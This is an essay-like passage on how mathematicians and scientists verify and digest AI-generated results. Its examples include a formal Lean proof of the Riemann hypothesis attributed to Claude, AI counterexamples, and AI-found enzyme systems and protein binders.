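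People need to read very little for the Riemann hypothesis, but much more for some other theorems. Xena describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and the guide's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most complicated of them carefully. In October 2026 OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its new theorems, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main result.

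### Trusting the axioms, the kernel and the hardware

The proof also depends on Lean's three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, which mathematicians do routinely. The last makes objects equal when a definition groups them together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. If these axioms contradicted one another, Lean could prove any statement. Con-leche's guarantee rules this out if set theory is consistent, and nobody has found a contradiction in set theory after about a century of use. Proving that set theory is consistent would require assumptions beyond set theory itself.

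Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, worry that people who trust a kernel must also trust the compiler, operating system and processor it depends on. Any of these, or the kernel itself, can be faulty. A bug in Coq's kernel once let it certify false theorems, and a popular Intel processor of 1994 made errors in division. If people check each system with another that they cannot fully inspect, that system needs checking too, and so on without end.

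Computers can make mistakes, but so can the people who would otherwise check the proof. Independent checks help just as independent readers do. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and several kernels written in different programming languages accepted it. If the proof were wrong, random hardware faults would have had to make many machines wrongly accept it.

Every kernel implements the same logic, so a flaw in that logic could make them all accept a proof of a false statement. The proof behind con-leche addresses this by justifying Lean's logic in terms of set theory. Together, these checks provide much better grounds for believing the theorem than the usual review of a long proof by a few experts, who might miss a mistake like Kempe's.

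### Whether a proof must be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede do not think this kind of certainty is enough to make something a proof. They observe that for most of history, proving a new theorem required a person to grasp the ideas that make it true. That person could then share the ideas with other mathematicians, who used them in their own work. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without relying on testimony, because anyone could in principle check it alone. Someone who accepts the Riemann hypothesis because a kernel approved 17 million unreadable lines gains no such ideas and has to rely on the machine.

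The point about testimony is the weaker part of the argument. De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge that mathematicians often trust results outside their expertise, and that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes. A mathematician who reads the statement of the Riemann hypothesis and runs a checker at home depends on other people less than one who cites a theorem from another field with a thousand-page proof. The philosopher Dag Prawitz, discussing the four-colour theorem, also thought that a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

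*Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) recounts a thought experiment by the mathematician Yehuda Rav about a machine called Pythiagora, which instantly reports whether any mathematical statement is true. If mathematicians only wanted certainty, they could stop proving theorems and just think of questions for the machine. Rav thought they would lose a great deal, because proofs contain methods and connections that a one-word answer leaves out. Mathematicians already look for new proofs of theorems they know to be true, which would be pointless if certainty were all they wanted.

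Certainty is still useful without an explanation. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can now use those results without the assumption, even though they cannot explain why the hypothesis is true. Understanding may also come later. Yu and Jia cite Newton's calculus, which people used for over a century before anyone made it rigorous.

De Toffoli and Duede's definition also makes it unclear when an argument becomes a proof. Mathematicians have begun to shorten and explain Claude's argument. If they eventually find it intelligible, it might count as a proof, even though it would have supported its conclusion just as well when it was released. One could avoid this problem by calling it a proof from the start, though a very unhelpful one.

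The hypothesis is true or false whichever description we choose. De Toffoli and Duede object to calling the formal record a proof and to treating such records as the goal of mathematics.

Writing a formal proof can help people understand the mathematics. When Gonthier's team formalised the four-colour theorem, having to spell out every step led them to simplifications and some new mathematics. Claude wrote the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians received it without the understanding that writing it themselves might have given them.

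## How mathematicians work out what an AI's proof says

Mathematicians now have to gain that understanding by taking apart a proof they did not write, which they call digestion. Three months before Claude's proof appeared, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) that a computer might soon certify an important theorem whose proof nobody could explain. His essay describes what has to happen to a proof before it is of much use to anyone.

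### From a first proof to the textbooks

Tao starts from the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and keeps adding to it, because a solution may be wrong, unreadable or ignored. He ends up with five stages:

1. A person or an AI generates a proof.
2. People or programs verify it.
3. Someone writes an exposition that other mathematicians can read.
4. Other mathematicians accept the result, which means digesting it and using it in their own work.
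5. The field absorbs the result into its standard theory. Textbooks then state it in its natural generality and give the best proof anyone has found, which is rarely the first.

AI has greatly sped up the first two stages. Tao expects it to help least with the last, which depends on broad agreement among people. If only the early stages speed up, proofs pile up waiting for the later ones. A database of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős already contains dozens of AI-generated proofs. For many of them, no expert has volunteered to check the proof, and some of the people who submitted them say they are not qualified to do so.

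AI systems will probably get better at exposition, but Tao thinks a text can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they usually leave signs of which parts they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. An AI may present routine and difficult steps in the same smooth prose, or spend pages on trivial points and hurry past the new idea. Tao learned a lot from unpolished papers by Jean Bourgain. He still has a page from 1991 that he covered in frustrated notes, and says the struggle taught him how Bourgain thought.

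A patient reader can follow every line of a polished proof without noticing which line matters. Extra time helps if the reader uses it to experiment, for example by trying to prove each step before reading its proof, or by dropping an assumption to see where the argument fails. It would be quicker if the author pointed out the difficult steps. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) considers it a basic duty of anyone who proves a theorem to explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known.

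Tao takes the purpose of this effort from William Thurston's 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, which judges mathematicians' work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math". De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, recall that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised Thurston, using one of his theorems to show how a great insight with incomplete proofs can hold a field back. Other mathematicians understood his idea but could not safely build on it. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has the opposite problem, because mathematicians can rely on the result but do not yet understand the idea behind it.

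Understanding also has practical value when a computer has already certified the answer. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know, and might get a correct answer to the wrong question.

### Results that people understood quickly

Some of the AI results of 2026 went through the middle stages within weeks. One was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses the first one. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that takes (u, v) to (u − v², v) reverses it.

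In 2026 Anthropic's model Fable showed that the Jacobian conjecture is false for three or more variables. A reader can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. But Weinreich points out in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) that it is much harder to see where the counterexample came from. Tao posted an explanation on 21 July, titled *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026).

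Weinreich objects that Tao's post reports thoughts that an AI generated while Tao was writing it, as Tao says in the post. He compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is certain to get at least a win or two draws, but only by relaying moves. The comparison would be fair to someone who pasted in an AI's explanation unread, but it is less fair to a mathematician who can test each idea and reject the bad ones, since students also understand ideas that they got from someone else. However, we can learn little from this case about how long Tao would have needed without an AI to ask.

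The quasi-Riemann hypothesis was harder. Mathematicians had long known that the zeta function has no zeros with a real part of 1 or more, but they could not rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. Under the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. The full Riemann hypothesis lowers that limit to ½. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker statement on 6 October 2026, along with 376 other results.

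Experts had worked out the argument by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). The proof combined known concepts in ways nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had expected such a proof to need new ones. It also used techniques that Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn, two of the people who worked to understand it, had helped invent. The thirteen days therefore followed years in which these readers had learned, and partly created, the mathematics the proof relies on.

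In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) proposed a way to use this and related new arguments. Every whole number above 1 factors into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow √−5, for example, then 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Gauss knew nine values of d for which the system built on √−d keeps unique factorisation, the largest being 163, and Heegner proved in 1952 that there is no tenth. Each of the new arguments should independently limit how large a tenth value could have been, and Tao invited people to calculate these limits with AI. Comparing the limits would show which version of the ideas is strongest and might suggest new arguments. Using a proof this way takes more understanding than following it, even if an AI does the tedious calculations.

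The Jacobian and quasi-Riemann cases are successes, and experts had strong reasons to work on them. OpenAI released hundreds of other results, many in write-ups that are hard to understand. In *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), four mathematicians invited everyone from students to professors to help rewrite them.

### The first two weeks of the Riemann proof

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Tao (2026) ranked it last of three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. The other two results were about equations for fluid flow. One had a readable proof, and the other had a rough write-up but a clear general strategy.

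The fluid results had the advantage of human authors who could explain the main ideas. In September, one of them, Tristan Buckmaster, had explained an earlier proof in the same line of work to Tao (2026) over the phone. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments. Alpöge could help less with the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints his announcement, in which he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

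The number theorist Michael Rubinstein wrote the first long explanation with the help of Claude and two other AI systems. It had 164 pages on 21 November and 265 the next day. Rubinstein derives the hypothesis from an upper limit on a certain sum over primes and their powers, together with two other estimates. The second version reduces the upper limit to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof is complete, so these gaps are only in the explanation. The explanation also works through the simplest case in full and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

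*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas, divides the argument into fourteen components and links them to the code. Most of the difficulty is in one estimate. The rest of the proof derives the Riemann hypothesis from this estimate by steps mathematicians understand well.

The estimate concerns how far the primes stray from their expected distribution. Choose a number y. For every power n of a prime p, up to y, calculate log p × (y/n − 1), and add up the results. The total should be close to

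y log y − (1 + γ)y + log 2π,

where γ is about 0.577 and the logarithms are natural ones. For y = 1,000,000, this formula gives about 12,238,297, and the Riemann hypothesis implies that the true total is within about 46 of it. In general, it limits the difference to about 0.046 × √y.

If the zeta function had a zero with a real part of ¾, for example, this limit would fail. The true total would swing above and below the formula by amounts that grew like y^¾. When y becomes 10,000 times larger, √y grows by a factor of 100, but y^¾ grows by a factor of 1,000, so the swings would eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √y.

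The proof rules out such a zero as follows:

1. It sets a ceiling, growing only slightly faster than √y, that the difference cannot exceed anywhere in certain long stretches of numbers. One such stretch might run from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are others as far out as one likes. The ceiling actually applies to a combination of this difference and similar ones, with positive weights so that the effects of a zero cannot cancel out.
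2. A zero with a real part above ½ would cause swings that broke through the ceiling somewhere in those stretches. So there is no such zero.
3. Apart from the negative even numbers, the zeros come in pairs on opposite sides of Riemann's line. Since none lie to the right of the line, none lie to the left either, and they must all be on it.

The hard part is proving the ceiling. The announcement describes Claude's method as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis that is simpler and concerns the number of solutions to equations in finite number systems. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, just as (x − 3)² is zero twice at x = 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions, and more repeats would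 lower that ceiling further.

Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero. Claude substituted a chain of operations called theta lifts, which each turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift stands in for one more repeat. For a sum over the numbers up to x, Claude proposed a chain of about √x lifts, or about 1,000 when x is a million. Alpöge singled this out as the step that would astonish other mathematicians.

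This outline gives the strategy but doesn't explain why a chain of lifts produces the ceiling. That part also uses deep results from several areas of number theory. The atlas reports separate machine checks showing that a ceiling of this kind implies the hypothesis. Only some of the steps behind the ceiling had been checked separately, so people could explain the end of the argument better than the beginning.

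On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted two much shorter versions of the Lean proof. Both prove the same theorems. The readable edition has about 300,000 lines. The compact edition has about 76,000, is about 230 times shorter than the original, and passed the same kinds of machine checks.

The original proof's size was little indication of how difficult its ideas were. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first estimated that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called the figure a joke. Alpöge also admitted that he had let the proof grow unchecked because he could not produce anything readable anyway, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

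On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, still regarded human understanding of the proof as a goal. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts that reaching it "will undoubtedly be arduous".

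Two weeks after the Riemann proof's release, mathematicians had an outline of it, a long guide with gaps, and a much shorter formal version. Experts had needed about as long to work through the quasi-Riemann proof.

### How long the proof would take to read

At 30 seconds a line, a person working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year would need about 142,000 hours, or 71 years, to read the original's 17 million lines of Lean.

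| Version | Lines | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Original (20 November) | 17 million | 71 working years |
| Readable edition (25 November) | 300,000 | 15 months |
| Compact edition (25 November) | 76,000 | 16 weeks |

In five days, the time needed to read the proof fell from more than a career to less than a university term or two, because the proof became shorter. A group could also have divided the reading of the original among its members, because few of its files had to be read in sequence. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of the proof's files, reports that the longest chain of files in which each one relies on the next contains only 203.

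After 16 weeks, though, a reader might have confirmed every line and still be unable to explain why the theta lifts work. Thirty seconds per line may also be too little for the compact edition. The edition meant for readers is about four times as long, presumably because compressing a proof can make each line harder to understand.

The reader's background matters more than the proof's length. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador used Claude to map how five Lean proofs draw on different parts of mathematics. He divided about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields, then assigned each Lean file to a field by the names it contained. By his count, the Riemann proof covers 12 fields, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps connect different fields. Both figures are higher than for the other four proofs. People found three of those four, including the proof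 of Fermat's Last Theorem.

The map is rough because Zador is not a mathematician and the sorting was automatic, relying on file names alone for two of the proofs. But if the count is approximately right, one person starting from scratch would have trouble learning all the necessary fields in a career. Number theorists already know several of them and can treat a familiar theorem as a single chunk, while an outsider would have to work through its parts. A group of specialists could cover the rest, although perhaps no single member would understand the whole proof.

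### How much of the work people did

AI systems did much of the work of explaining these proofs as well as finding them. They contributed to Tao's post on the Jacobian conjecture, Rubinstein's guide, the shorter editions and Zador's map. AI has also written introductions for beginners, such as *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), an interactive explanation of the zeta function that Fable 5.2 produced at a biologist's request. The zeta function is easier for a model to explain than these proofs, because people have been finding better ways to explain it since the nineteenth century.

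The dates therefore do not show how long unaided readers would have needed. Nobody writes and understands 265 pages of new number theory in two days. A human proof illustrates how much AI can speed up reading. On 20 November Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft, written without AI, which also aimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). About eight hours after it became public, Vakil noted that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

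Relying on AI explanations is also risky because the explanation may not match the proof. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, does not correspond to the written proof published with it. Someone might understand the written proof perfectly and still not know why the Lean proof works. The written proof could also be wrong, since Lean did not check it.

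Weinreich thinks the whole approach is mistaken, because mathematicians properly understand an argument only by writing it themselves. Writing does force people to notice what they have skipped, but Weinreich's claim is too strong, because every mathematician learned most of what they know from books by other people. Students come to understand what they read by solving problems with it, and readers of an AI's explanation could do the same.

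Tao's suggested test is whether a result's authors could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, however they came to understand it. He would not publish a result that failed this test, and he considers a proof incomplete if nobody can explain it, even after a computer has verified it. A speaker who had only memorised an AI's summary would probably struggle with questions from an expert audience.

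No experts in these cases worked on an AI's proof for years and failed to understand it. That is mildly encouraging, but the oldest case dates from July, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas in the Riemann proof to take years. The cases also provide little evidence about whether an AI could use concepts that people cannot form. The quasi-Riemann proof combined ideas that mathematicians already had, and Zador reports that the Riemann proof, as far as anyone can yet tell, needed no new kind of mathematics either. AI systems learned their mathematics from textbooks and papers that people had written for one another. A proof based on a theory that a system had developed on its own over many years would be a harder test.

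Time also helps only if people spend it studying the proof. In September, before OpenAI announced its result, Tao (2026) worried that an AI solution could spoil the Navier–Stokes problem as a source of further advances. Engineers and weather forecasters can already simulate fluids without a solution, so the problem was valuable mainly for the methods people would invent while working on it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes rewarding mathematicians for a new and compelling explanation as they used to be rewarded for proving an open problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis will attract readers without such a reward, but a correct proof of an obscure theorem might go unexplained indefinitely.

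## Why scientific reasoning is harder to follow than a game or a proof

Mathematicians who study an AI's formal proof already know that its conclusion is correct, because a proof checker has verified it. No such program can certify that a drug is safe, so someone who studies an AI's argument in biology or medicine usually has to judge whether the claim is true while still working out what the argument is. Parts of the argument may also depend on facts that nobody has observed yet.

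### The parts of a scientific claim

Suppose an AI claims that a new molecule will slow a joint disease without harming patients later. It argues that a certain protein inflames the joints and that the molecule blocks this protein. The claim has at least six parts, and a reader who takes the time can check something about each.

| Part of the claim | What a patient reader can check | What needs new observations |
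|---|---|---|
| Background facts: patients have unusually high levels of the protein | Whether the cited studies report this | Whether those studies measured the protein correctly |
| Concepts: the patients all have one disease, and "slowing" it means less damage on X-rays | Whether other definitions would change the result | Whether patients with less damage on X-rays feel and move better |
| Causal model: the protein causes the damage | Whether another explanation fits the same data | What happens to the joints when a drug blocks the protein |
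| Weighing of evidence: most studies support the model | Whether the AI left out studies or relied on weak ones | Which of two conflicting studies is right |
| Prediction: treated patients will have a third less damage after two years | Whether this follows from the model, and what result would refute it | How fast the disease now progresses without treatment |
| Test: a trial comparing treated and untreated patients | Whether the trial is large and long enough to detect harm | The results, including harm that appears years later |

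Even background facts can contain serious mistakes. Biologists locate a gene by its coordinates in a particular "build", or release, of a reference genome, and the same coordinates can point to different DNA in another build. In a post on AI agents in biology, Anthropic warns that using the wrong build can invalidate everything a researcher concludes from the data. A reader can catch that mistake by looking up the coordinates again, but can't look up whether a technician mislabelled a blood sample.

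The causal model is harder to check, because a useless molecule can look effective. Suppose 10 per cent of mild cases and 50 per cent of severe cases get worse, with or without the molecule. If doctors gave it to 900 mild and 100 severe patients, 140 of them would get worse. If another 100 mild and 900 severe patients went without it, 460 of them would get worse. The molecule would seem to prevent more than two-thirds of the deterioration. A reader who knows how severe each case was can find the error by comparing patients whose cases were equally severe. If nobody recorded severity, the reader may suspect the problem but will need a new trial that assigns treatment at random to settle it.

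Published studies can also conflict for reasons that are easy to miss. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) cites research on which patients respond to metformin, where small differences in study design led to opposite conclusions. Someone who read the studies closely might learn why they disagree but not which conclusion is right.

### Four differences from chess and formal proof

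The rules of chess determine whether a move is legal, and Lean's kernel determines whether a step in a proof is valid. No comparable rule determines whether mice are similar enough to people for a result in mice to count as evidence about people. Scientists learn to make such judgements partly through practice, and experts often disagree about them.

Given time, people can turn some of this judgement into explicit rules. Anthropic describes how the team behind Biomni, a system that gives an AI hundreds of biology tools, found that Claude approached diagnosing rare diseases differently from a clinician. The team interviewed an expert, wrote out the expert's method step by step and taught it to Claude, which then performed well. To follow a superhuman AI's judgement, people would need to learn its method from the AI, which might not be able to state it.

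Scientific evidence also supports a conclusion without proving it, so a scientific argument tends to become less certain with each step it relies on, whereas a valid proof is equally certain at any length. If ten independent steps are each 95 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent.

Showing that a drug causes no harm is especially hard. Suppose 3,000 people take a drug and none develops a certain liver problem. If the drug causes the problem in one person in 1,000, there is still about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no cases, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Rereading the trial report will not remove that doubt, and following more patients will only reduce it.

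A reader may also lack the concepts that an argument uses. Asimov Press cites germ theory, evolution and quantum mechanics as theories that changed the basic concepts of their fields, and notes that the philosopher Thomas Kuhn called the old and new frameworks "incommensurable". A doctor in 1800 with no concept of a germ could have washed their hands as instructed and verified that it worked by counting deaths before and after, but could not have followed the explanation. With time, a reader can learn a missing concept if someone can teach it, as schools now teach children about germs. But changes in a field's basic concepts used to take generations, and Asimov Press thinks AI systems could compress them into years or months.

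The amount of data behind an AI's judgement is a separate obstacle. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how Claude searched a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. Someone who looked at one cluster a second, without sleeping, would need 60 years to see them all and would remember very few. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network slightly after each batch of examples, so the network can pick up regularities too faint to notice in any single example. A community could divide the reading among its members, but then no member would acquire the judgement that comes from having seen everything. People can still test the AI's judgement on new cases.

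### Prediction without understanding

If an AI's predictions keep passing such tests, people might ask why they need to understand it. In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay for The Transmitter, Zador (2026) argues that prediction and understanding went together for most of the history of science, and that AI is separating them. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical spike of a nerve cell with equations in four variables. The equations predict the spike's shape and also explain it as the result of the interplay between sodium entering quickly and potassium leaving slowly. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is very accurate but gives people no comparable explanation to reason with.

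Zador argues that people feel they understand a theory when it is small enough to simulate in their heads. Hodgkin and Huxley's model has four variables, about as many as people could relate at once in the bar-graph experiments. An AI can hold far more at once, so it has less need to compress what it learns.

This standard is somewhat too strict. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, but nobody can work out the paths of eight planets in their head. People still understand orbits because they grasp the law and do the calculations on paper or a computer. Likewise, people might understand an AI's theory with forty parts if each part made sense alone and the parts interacted in simple ways.

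Zador also describes an experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who used Newton's laws to simulate tens of millions of orbits and trained a network on them. The network predicted the planets' positions very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict the force of gravity, its answers implied different laws for different subsets of the data. It had learned a set of shortcuts that worked for the solar systems in its training data. Zador compares these shortcuts to epicycles, the circles upon circles that astronomers used to predict the planets' positions for a thousand years before Newton.

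The experiment is a good reason not to infer a correct theory from accurate predictions. *Nautilus* reports a similar result from 2020, when Tatiana Engel and Mikhail Genkin tested flexible models on artificial data whose source they knew and found that some of the best predictors least resembled the system that had produced the data. But neither case shows an AI reasoning in a way that people cannot grasp. Vafa's team knew the short theory that the network had failed to find.

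Schwartz (2022), in *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, discusses how physicists identify top quarks, unstable particles that they detect only through their decay products. The traditional method looks for familiar signs, such as evidence of a particle called the W boson. A neural network trained on simulated decays, with no physics built in, performs significantly better. Researchers can extract a few familiar quantities from the network, but it always outperforms those quantities on their own. Schwartz thinks the network's power comes from what these quantities leave out, and expects that part to grow.

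Schwartz suggests that machines may use concepts more powerful than the symmetries physicists rely on, and that people may never understand some of them. The quark example does not establish this, because the network's advantage might come from thousands of small, simple corrections of little interest rather than from a deep concept. Physicists can verify the network's performance without knowing where its advantage comes from, because in a simulation they know which decays came from a top quark.

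Mario Krenn and colleagues argue that a machine that understands something should be able to transfer that knowledge to a person. Schwartz replies that we do not expect to teach calculus to a cat. Krenn's condition is a reasonable test of whether a machine has understood something in a way that is useful to us, but some machines may not pass it. In *On interpretability in AI* (2022), Golubeva rejects Schwartz's view that interpretability is neither achievable nor necessary, and points out that neural networks are brittle and fail unexpectedly. In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner deny that neuroscientists face any fundamental trade-off between prediction and understanding, although they accept that the networks are hard to understand.

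Zador's claim in April 2026 that AI models had not yet learned to explain is also out of date. By the end of that year, AI systems had helped write explanations of the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof. An AI that can only predict is therefore a poor guide to what a patient reader could learn from one that can also explain.

### Using results that people only partly understand

The main reply to Zador and Schwartz is that people often act sensibly on results they cannot fully explain. Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI* and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting an AI, and that people instead need to interact with the system and see how it behaves.

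The case of metformin supports this reply. Doctors do not need to know exactly how the drug works to decide whom to treat, what dose to give and which side effects to watch for. Asimov Press traces its history through herbal medicine, chemical purification, animal studies and clinical trials, followed by some 70 years of use, and each stage gave people a further reason to trust it. An AI could recommend an equally good drug that has no such history, and people would then have to gather the evidence themselves.

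Asimov Press also argues that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret. People do need to understand the instructions for a new drug, since a factory has to know what to make and a doctor has to know when to prescribe it, but that doesn't mean anyone has to understand why the drug works.

Testing alone is less reliable when people use a prediction to change what they do. Researchers trained a model on hospital records to decide which pneumonia patients most needed a bed. It learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but doctors knew this and treated those patients aggressively, so more of them survived. The prediction would have passed a test on more records of the same kind, but a hospital that acted on it would have withdrawn the care that kept those patients alive. The researchers caught the mistake because the model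 was simple enough to read.

Understanding a result also helps people find the next one. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "rootless" for results that people can check but that nobody understands well enough to teach or extend. A patient loses little by taking a rootless drug, but a chemist will find the drug harder to improve.

Learning new concepts can sometimes help people follow reasoning they couldn't follow before. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves had help from a source that already contained the knowledge, as did the sixteenth-century pupil learning about the bomb. Scientific concepts must also be checked against the world. A chess player can try a new idea on a board at once, but a biologist who learns an AI's concept of a new type of disease still has to find out whether real patients fit it.

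### The repeats that Claude found in viral DNA

Checking a finding can be very different from establishing how an AI reached it, as one discovery shows. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unfamiliar enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes its three parts: a reverse transcriptase, which copies RNA into DNA, and beside it a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a DNA repeat.

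The array resembles the one in CRISPR that stores guides for directing a well-known gene-editing tool to its target. Its repeats are each about 200 letters long, so even the largest array has only about 4,200 letters. Anyone with the sequence can line up the repeats and count them in an afternoon.

Finding out what the system does is much harder. Anthropic's scientists showed that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up to 8 per cent of its RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they matter. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on these RNAs, and nobody knew the system's function. Reading the sequence for longer might suggest possible functions, but choosing between them would take experiments.

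Biologists disagree about how much credit noticing a pattern deserves on its own. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that noticing a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that working out what it does is the real discovery. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) points out that CRISPR was first noticed as an unusual repeat. That comparison supports both sides, since CRISPR became useful only after people worked out its function.

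People can also follow much of the search. Scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems, and its agents worked for 21.5 hours across 949 sessions. They collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partners and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent made the key observation while looking through the DNA next to an unusual enzyme, where it noted a repeat visible "by eye". Before reporting the repeat, the agent counted its copies and checked known systems and published research for anything similar.

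The sessions used 215.6 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person could read that much in about five working years. Yoon and colleagues went beyond the transcripts by linking the agent's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

Even so, it is unclear how much people contributed. Anthropic says its scientists gave only high-level direction. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts and analyses of the same systems in a private Claude account, and called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as his own. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not allege deliberate copying, but thinks it more plausible that the search relied on considerable prior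 knowledge and human direction. Anthropic denies that Claude learned from his conversations. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the six people who wrote the study are senior molecular biologists, and described such AI systems as good at "grunt work" under expert direction.

A transcript can show what an agent looked at and wrote, but it shows less about how much the choice of task, the tools or the training steered the agent towards that DNA. Researchers could test this by repeating the search with different briefs, including some written by people who know little about these enzymes, though that would again require new observations.

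None of this affects whether the repeats exist, but for other kinds of findings, the strength of the evidence depends partly on how the search was done. Suppose each of the 3,564 candidate families had a one-in-1,000 chance of showing some striking pattern by accident. We would then expect three or four of them to show it, and a reader who saw only the best example would be far too impressed. A long run of matching 200-letter repeats is too orderly to be a likely accident, but chance would be a serious worry for a weak correlation between a gene and a disease. A formal proof avoids this problem because it is valid no matter how many other arguments the AI tried first.

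### Testing a hypothesis without following it

An experiment can sometimes settle an AI's hypothesis even if nobody knows why the AI proposed it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on Claude's designs for binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. Each design amounts to a hypothesis that the protein will stick to its target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

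The tests confirmed 354 of 1,320 designs, about 27 per cent, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), compared with 10 to 15 per cent typically in the field. At least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets, but Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that success rates for individual targets ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. A judge who accepted every design would have been wrong nearly three times out of four. The laboratory identified the designs that worked without anyone having to follow Claude's reasoning.

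eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, for a target called RBX1, 40 per cent of the designs from one Claude model worked, compared with 3.7 per cent of those from an earlier human competition. The two groups worked at different times and may have had different tools, so the figures do not measure ability alone. They do show that researchers can use experiments to test designs from a system that outperforms the people it is compared with.

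The laboratory tests took weeks and measured only binding. Claude also designed 12 proteins that bind the human, monkey and mouse versions of TNFα, an inflammatory protein that the drug Humira blocks, so researchers could study the same design in animals before giving it to people. They would still need toxicology, animal studies and clinical trials to learn whether it slowed a disease safely.

Anthropic observes that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. An AI's success in those areas is weak evidence that it is right about harm that would take decades to appear.

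## Dividing a long argument into parts that people can check

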